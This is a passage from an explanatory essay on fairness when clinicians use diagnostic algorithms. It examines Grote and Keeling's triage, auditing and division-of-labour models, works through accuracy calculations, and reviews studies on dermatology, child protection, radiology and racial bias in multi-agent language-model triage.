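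In the triage model, an algorithm first decides which patients see a specialist. Grote and Keeling's example is an algorithm that checks retinal scans for diabetic eye disease in places where specialists are scarce. They point out that it will not refer patients whose disease it misses. For those patients, its decision is in effect final. By the standard of the January paper, a bias in the algorithm's misses therefore matters in itself, even though a clinician makes the final decision about the patients it refers.

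In the auditing model, the clinician diagnoses first, and the algorithm raises a flag if her diagnosis is not on its own list of plausible ones. It could also detect patterns across many patients, such as a cardiologist often misreading the heart traces of cocaine users, or signs that a clinician is tired. This model seems the most promising for correcting a clinician's bias, because it can reveal an error that she would not notice in any single case. However, Grote and Keeling warn that such supervision can become paternalistic.

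Grote and Keeling propose the division of labour standard for choosing between the arrangements. Under this standard, tasks should be split between clinicians and algorithms so that no other split would lead to better health outcomes. They propose it because a clinician's time is limited. If an algorithm can check for sepsis, the clinician can use that time for something only she can do, such as making sure a patient understands an operation before consenting. The outcomes they count include fairness and patient satisfaction as well as health. They do not explain how to weigh these against each other, so the standard cannot be used to rank two arrangements when one is fairer and the other more accurate.

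### Can two biases cancel out?

Grote and Keeling test the models with invented numbers. A clinician and an algorithm examine the same X-rays and classify patients' pain. The clinician correctly classifies 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, while the algorithm correctly classifies 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients. Grote and Keeling say that if the clinician and algorithm average their judgments, accuracy will be 80% for both groups, so the final decisions will be fair. If the algorithm instead diagnoses all the Black patients and the clinician all the white patients, accuracy will be 90% for both groups.

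Grote and Keeling reject this second arrangement as crude. Handing underserved patients to a machine while others see a doctor might be degrading, and the clinician would have no reason to examine her own prejudices. They prefer that the clinician and the algorithm both assess every case, with a confidence level for each judgment. The clinician then defers to the algorithm whenever her confidence is low and the algorithm's is high, which they say also gives 90% for both groups.

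Combined accuracy may not be 80%, because averaging two judgments does not average their accuracy. If the clinician's and the algorithm's mistakes are independent, then in each group both are right in 63% of cases, both are wrong in 3%, and they disagree in the other 34%. Combined accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 63% to 97%, depending on which is more confident when they disagree. It is 80% if each is equally likely to prevail in any disagreement.

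Even if accuracy is 80%, averaging can lead to more mistakes overall than the clinician would make alone. Among 1,000 patients of whom 160 are Black, about the share in the knee data, the clinician alone would misjudge 48 Black and 84 white patients. Averaging would change this to 32 and 168, which is 16 fewer Black patients but 84 more white patients. Grote and Keeling acknowledge that averaging is less accurate than their other arrangements, but not that it could be less accurate than using no algorithm.

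The confidence rule has a different weakness. If the clinician is equally confident about all patients of the same race, and her confidence matches her accuracy, she will defer on every Black patient and on no white patient, so the final decisions will be the same as under the crude arrangement. If her confidence varies from case to case, the rule may do better than 90%, but nothing guarantees that it will do equally well for both groups. The rule also requires her to know that she is less reliable with Black patients, which a biased clinician may well not know, though Grote and Keeling state that they assume well-calibrated confidence.

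Grote and Keeling admit that the rule leaves the clinician's bias in place, and suggest that the algorithm could also teach her by showing which parts of an X-ray influenced its score. She would have to diagnose some Black patients herself, under supervision. If she diagnosed a fifth of them at her old accuracy, overall accuracy for Black patients would be 86% until she improved or a supervisor caught her mistakes.

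How much clinicians follow the algorithm therefore matters as much as how accurate it is. The following calculation is not in Grote and Keeling's paper but uses their numbers. Suppose that the clinician adopts the algorithm's answer for a share b of Black patients and a share w of white patients, regardless of whether it is right. Accuracy is then:

- Black patients: 0.7 × (1 − b) + 0.9 × b = 0.7 + 0.2b
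- White patients: 0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.7 × w = 0.9 − 0.2w

Accuracy is equal for the two groups only when b + w = 1. A clinician who follows the algorithm 20% of the time in both groups reaches 74% for Black patients and 86% for white patients, so most of the original gap remains. Accuracy can also be equal but low. If she follows the algorithm for every white patient and no Black patient, accuracy is 70% in both groups.

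Real people are somewhat more likely to adopt an algorithm's answer when it is right. At the average rates that Berger and colleagues measured, a clinician who disagrees with the algorithm would adopt its answer 34% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. If mistakes are independent, final decisions would be right for 78% of Black patients and 87% of white patients. In the alternative with a tiebreaker, the final decision is right whenever at least two of the three judges (two clinicians and the algorithm) are right. If each clinician has accuracy h, the algorithm has accuracy a, and mistakes are again independent, the accuracy is h² + 2h(1 − h)a, or 87% for Black patients and 94% for white patients.

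| How the final decision is made | Accuracy, Black patients | Accuracy, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 70% | 90% |
| Algorithm alone | 90% | 70% |
| Clinician follows the algorithm 20% of the time | 74% | 86% |
| Clinician follows it at the rates in Berger and colleagues | 78% | 87% |
| Clinician follows it 50% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| Two independent clinicians and the algorithm | 87% | 94% |
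| Algorithm for Black patients, clinician for white patients | 90% | 90% |
| Clinician for Black patients, algorithm for white patients | 70% | 70% |

The tiebreaker figures are probably too high, since Berger and colleagues found that people and algorithms tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Part of the improvement also comes from the second clinician, not the algorithm.

### Is equal accuracy the same as fairness?

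In their conclusion, Grote and Keeling write that unfair algorithmic decisions can be tolerated "if, and only if" the resulting final decisions are fair. Their example gives reason to doubt both the "if" and the "only if".

The "if" is too permissive, because equal accuracy is not enough. Splitting patients by race makes final decisions equally accurate for both groups, at the highest level Grote and Keeling consider without a teaching role for the algorithm, yet they still find it unacceptable. They could reply that degrading treatment is wrong without being unfair, which would preserve their claim that complaints about fairness concern only final decisions. But then fair final decisions would not be enough to make an algorithm permissible. If they said instead that degrading treatment makes the final decision itself unfair, they could no longer measure fairness by comparing the two groups'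 accuracy, as they do in the example.

The "only if" is too strict, at least if fairness means equal accuracy. Suppose a tool raises accuracy from 70% to 85% for Black patients and from 90% to 92% for white patients, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 7. The rule forbids this tool because the final decisions are still not equally accurate, but it allows averaging, which leaves both groups at 80%. Both groups would be better off with the forbidden tool, so the rule runs into the problem of levelling down again.

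A more plausible rule would allow a biased algorithm if it makes final decisions fairer without making them worse for disadvantaged patients. Grote and Keeling come close to this when they write that such algorithms must serve "the aim of health equity". This weaker rule would permit the tool, but it would need a limit on how much accuracy other patients may lose. Without that limit, it would permit the averaging that exposed 84 more white patients to a mistake in order to spare 16 Black patients.

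Grote and Keeling also treat fairness differently in the two papers. In January they tied it to patients' claims, but in August they measured it by accuracy and said that any parity criterion for classifications would work. The choice matters because equal accuracy can hide unequal treatment of people in need.

Hellman's test for Greens and Blues, for instance, was almost equally accurate for both groups but missed a far larger share of ill Blues than of ill Greens. If final decisions had the same pattern of errors, they would be nearly fair by the measure Grote and Keeling use in August but clearly unfair by their January theory.

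A correct diagnosis also doesn't satisfy a patient's claim to treatment unless the patient is then treated. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues found that white patients had knee replacements at a 50% higher rate than Black patients after adjustment for X-ray grade, pain, age, sex and patient group. Some of that difference may reflect patients' preferences, which the data did not include. But if Black patients who want surgery are less likely to get it, an algorithm that made diagnoses equally accurate for both groups would not remove that unfairness.

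## What must be shown before such an algorithm is used, and what have studies found?

One objection to their proposal, which Grote and Keeling raise themselves, is that an algorithm can make diagnoses fairer without addressing the causes of unequal health. They call this danger "solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for trying to fix social problems with technology. Health injustices usually have a mix of social, economic and psychological causes, and a technical remedy may make them worse. Grote and Keeling admit that earlier attempts to correct injustice with algorithms have a poor record. But unequal care has persisted for decades, so they think it would be a mistake to ignore what algorithms might contribute. They propose five safeguards and consider each one necessary before anyone uses an affirmative algorithm.

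### The five safeguards

Developers must clearly specify what the algorithm is for, how clinicians should use it, and why anyone should expect it to work. The knee algorithm does not meet this requirement, because nobody has established that Black patients' additional pain comes from the knee. A new grading scale suited to a more varied population might also do the same job more simply.

The algorithm's function must also remain stable. A clinic might start by having both a clinician and the algorithm assess every X-ray, but later let the algorithm diagnose Black patients alone because this is cheaper. Such changes tend to be gradual, so Grote and Keeling recommend being open about the intended function and conducting regular audits.

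Evaluation must cover more than one metric. The knee algorithm could improve diagnoses while damaging patients' relationships with their doctors. It could also do harm indirectly if having it led a hospital to do less to reduce racial stereotypes among staff.

The people affected must take part in planning, since they may foresee harms that developers miss. For the knee algorithm, this would presumably mean consulting Black and low-income patients with knee pain.

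Finally, there must be robust evidence that the algorithm helps in practice. Grote and Keeling consider this perhaps the most important requirement, because developers usually test only an algorithm's statistical properties. They call for field trials, possibly randomised, alongside interviews or observation in clinics. They were surprised that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI did not explain how developers should produce this evidence.

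The demand for evidence could partly replace the demand for a clear purpose. If a randomised trial showed that patients recovered better when surgeons used the knee algorithm's score, that would be a good reason to use it even if nobody knew which features of the knee it detected. A plausible causal explanation without a trial would be a much weaker reason. Grote and Keeling do not say how large a benefit a trial would have to show, or who should decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

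### Is the algorithm the right thing to judge?

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, takes a stronger view. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. In his view, fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the institution, its staff and the people it makes decisions about. An algorithm alone is not the kind of thing that can be fair or unfair.

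One of his examples comes from Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants after judges began using risk scores to set bail. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, while releases within any one county increased by similar amounts for both races. Megan Stevenson, who studied the change, did not attribute the disparity to greater racial bias in the scores. Neither an audit of the algorithm nor a study of a single courtroom would have revealed this disparity. The same could happen in medicine if hospitals with mostly white patients made better use of an algorithm than other hospitals.

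Up to this point Narayanan largely agrees with Grote and Keeling, who also look beyond the algorithm. But they still compare groups, which he considers too narrow. He points out that even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, it could be unjust to detain people for crimes they have not yet committed. He also describes companies that advertise bias audits of their hiring software without good evidence that it can identify suitable employees. A medical algorithm could likewise treat every group equally but be useless to all of them.

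Narayanan's claim about statistical properties seems too sweeping for some medical uses. The hospital used the cost algorithm's score to select patients automatically, so the algorithm's bias directly affected who was selected. Narayanan does accept that fairness metrics can alert people to discrimination. How closely an algorithm's statistical properties match the results for patients probably depends on how much clinicians change its decisions, which researchers can measure.

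### What happens when people use algorithms

In 2022, Grote and Keeling relied mainly on an experiment Green and Chen published in 2019. Participants recruited online assessed criminal defendants using an algorithm's risk scores. Grote and Keeling report that the participants often departed from the scores, and tended to raise them for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Green and Chen called this "disparate interaction". Grote and Keeling thought it could plausibly also affect the grading of knee pain, but knew of no similar study in healthcare.

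Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, came close to providing one. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, among others, to diagnose skin diseases from single photographs. The physicians first listed up to three diagnoses, then saw an algorithm's suggestion and chose whether to adopt it. The standard version of the algorithm was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin tones. Without its help, participants were 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

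On the eight main diseases, the algorithm raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care physicians. But it also widened the gap in primary care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin by 5 percentage points. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists. They suggest that an algorithm's diagnosis helps only if the physician can judge whether to rule it out, and that primary care physicians may know too little about how diseases look on dark skin.

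This result supports Grote and Keeling's claim that a fair algorithm does not guarantee fair final decisions. It is also a real example of a tool that their rule would forbid even though it helps both groups. Primary care physicians' accuracy rose 9 points on average, more than the gap grew, so it must have risen on dark skin too. Groh and colleagues leave open how to weigh accuracy against fairness in such a case.

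Small design choices also mattered in their experiment. Physicians chose the button for replacing the leading diagnosis 9 points less often when it came last instead of first. The main limitation is that physicians judged one photograph at a time, with no patient to examine or question.

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, measured what happened to people after real decisions, though in child protection rather than medicine. Teams of social workers in a Colorado county decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers tracked their health through hospital records.

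Access to the score reduced an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. Admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, though this estimate narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. The teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate children with high scores more often. Grimon and Mills think the score spared the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. If so, nobody could have predicted the benefit from the accuracy of the score alone.

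The evidence on fairness is weaker. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, but Grimon and Mills traced it to a software error and withdrew it. They also found that teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and that this difference largely disappeared when teams had the score. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

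Neither experiment can show how clinicians' reliance on an algorithm changes over years of use. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists before and after their hospital system introduced an AI tool. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged in the first year of use, but 12% by the second year. When the tool found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

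The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot yet distinguish between these explanations. Individual radiologists also differed widely from the averages, with some still rejecting half of the flags and others accepting nearly all of them. The analysis compares radiologists, not patients from different social groups, so it offers no direct evidence on fairness.

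Even so, the change in reliance matters for Grote and Keeling's argument. With their invented accuracy figures, a clinician who relied on the algorithm for 20% of all patients would be 12 points more accurate for white patients, but one who relied on it for 80% would be 12 points more accurate for Black patients. The unfairness would reverse without any change to the algorithm or its official function. Regular audits therefore need to examine how clinicians use an algorithm as well as what its developers intended.

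Several AI systems might instead check one another. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested this with language models, AI systems that generate text. They made versions of 120 real emergency cases that differed only in the patient's race. In teams of five, copies of the same model judged each case separately, then discussed it and agreed on how urgently the patient needed care. The researchers tried five models and four ways of arranging the discussion.

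In all 20 combinations, the Black version of the patients received more urgent care on average than the white version. The gaps were small, from 0.02 to 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale. A gap of 0.05 would result if one Black patient in 20 moved up by one level. Telling the models to be fair at the final step barely changed the gaps. Removing all mention of race at that step also had little effect, because race had already influenced the urgency ratings that the models passed on. Asking every model to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

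Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was almost the same for both races, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the problem. They regard the gap as a harm even though it favours Black patients, because care should depend on need. Grote and Keeling's January theory leads to the same conclusion, since two patients who differ only in race have equally strong claims.

The bias was also invisible in any single case, because each rating looked reasonable. A clinician reviewing the final decision could have corrected for it only if someone had compared many cases and told her about it. One simple remedy was to withhold the patient's race from every model from the start. This removed the gap by design and hardly affected accuracy, though other details in real records can still reveal a patient's race.

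None of these studies compared how patients from different groups fared after clinicians treated them with an algorithm's help:

| Study | Medical setting? | Human decisions? | Group differences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | No, criminal justice | Yes, online participants | Yes, by race |
| Groh and colleagues | Yes, but only photographs | Yes, physicians | Yes, by skin tone |
| Grimon and Mills | No, but with hospital records | Yes, social workers | Yes, but with imprecise results |
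| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | Yes, routine care | Yes, radiologists | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, past emergency cases | No | Yes, by race |

### Judging a tool by purpose and by health

Both philosophers later worked on how to evaluate such tools. In *Fairness as adequacy*, Grote judges models by whether they are fit for a given purpose, which develops the requirement of a clear purpose in the 2022 safeguards. On this approach, the knee algorithm might be adequate for deciding which patients should have a second examination but not which should have surgery.

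Keeling co-wrote a framework for measuring whether a tool works best where health is worst. Schaekermann and Horn (2024), in *HEAL*, describe its four steps:

1. Choose the factors associated with unequal health, such as race, sex or age, and a measure of the tool's performance.
2. Measure the existing differences in health between the groups.
3. Measure the tool's performance for each group.
4. Estimate how likely it is that the tool performs better for groups with worse health.

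The framework thus treats as desirable the kind of unequal performance that Grote and Keeling had defended as permissible. The team applied it to an algorithm that identifies skin conditions from photographs and a short medical history, using 5,420 cases. They measured health by years of life lost to skin conditions or years lived with disability. The estimated likelihood that the algorithm favoured the groups with worse health was 80.5% for race and ethnicity and 92.1% for sex. For age, the algorithm did well on cancers but badly on other conditions, because it did not perform best for people over 70, who had the worst health outcomes from those conditions. A later review, *Economic, ethical, and regulatory dimensions of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, gives the score for older adults with non-cancer conditions as 0.0%.

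A developer could raise a tool's HEAL score by levelling down, which means making the tool worse for healthier groups. Schaekermann and Horn compare two models that are both 75% accurate for the less healthy group. One is 70% accurate for the healthier group and the other is 80% accurate. The first gets the better HEAL score although it is no more accurate for either group. They therefore add the condition that neither outcomes nor performance may get worse than they are now for any group. This condition directly addresses levelling down, which Grote and Keeling's 2022 rule did not.

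In another respect, the framework is a step back from the 2022 argument, because it assesses the algorithm's performance rather than the final decisions. Schaekermann and Horn acknowledge that it cannot show whether a tool will reduce differences in health. That would require knowing what happens to patients before and after anyone uses the tool.

Differences in performance are also difficult to interpret. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible algorithm will usually perform differently across groups if the groups differ in health or circumstances. Suppose an algorithm correctly gives every white patient a risk of 10% or 90%, and every Black patient a risk of 30% or 70%. If it predicts illness whenever the risk is above 50%, it will be right for 90% of white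 patients and 70% of Black patients. No algorithm could do better with the same information, so making accuracy equal would require making it worse for white patients.

These are the same accuracy figures that Grote and Keeling gave their imaginary clinician. In their example the gap is evidence of a failing, because the algorithm reaches 90% for Black patients from the same X-rays. With a real tool, people may not know how accurate a diagnosis the available information allows. The same problem affects HEAL, since a tool could score well only because the less healthy groups had cases that were easier to diagnose.

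Pfohl and colleagues also recommend comparing an algorithm's performance in a particular group with its performance in the whole population, reweighted to give more weight to patients who resemble those in the group, for example in their symptoms or risk scores. If the algorithm performs equally well in both, the difference in symptoms or risk can explain the original performance gap. If a gap remains, something else is responsible. The evaluator needs some knowledge of what causes the illness to choose the right characteristics. A poor algorithm can still pass this check if it performs equally poorly for similar patients in every group.

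The team tested the method on simulated data and on American census data about income and health insurance, but not on clinical decisions. The method also cannot detect a badly chosen target, so a check of the cost algorithm's spending forecasts could have revealed no problem.
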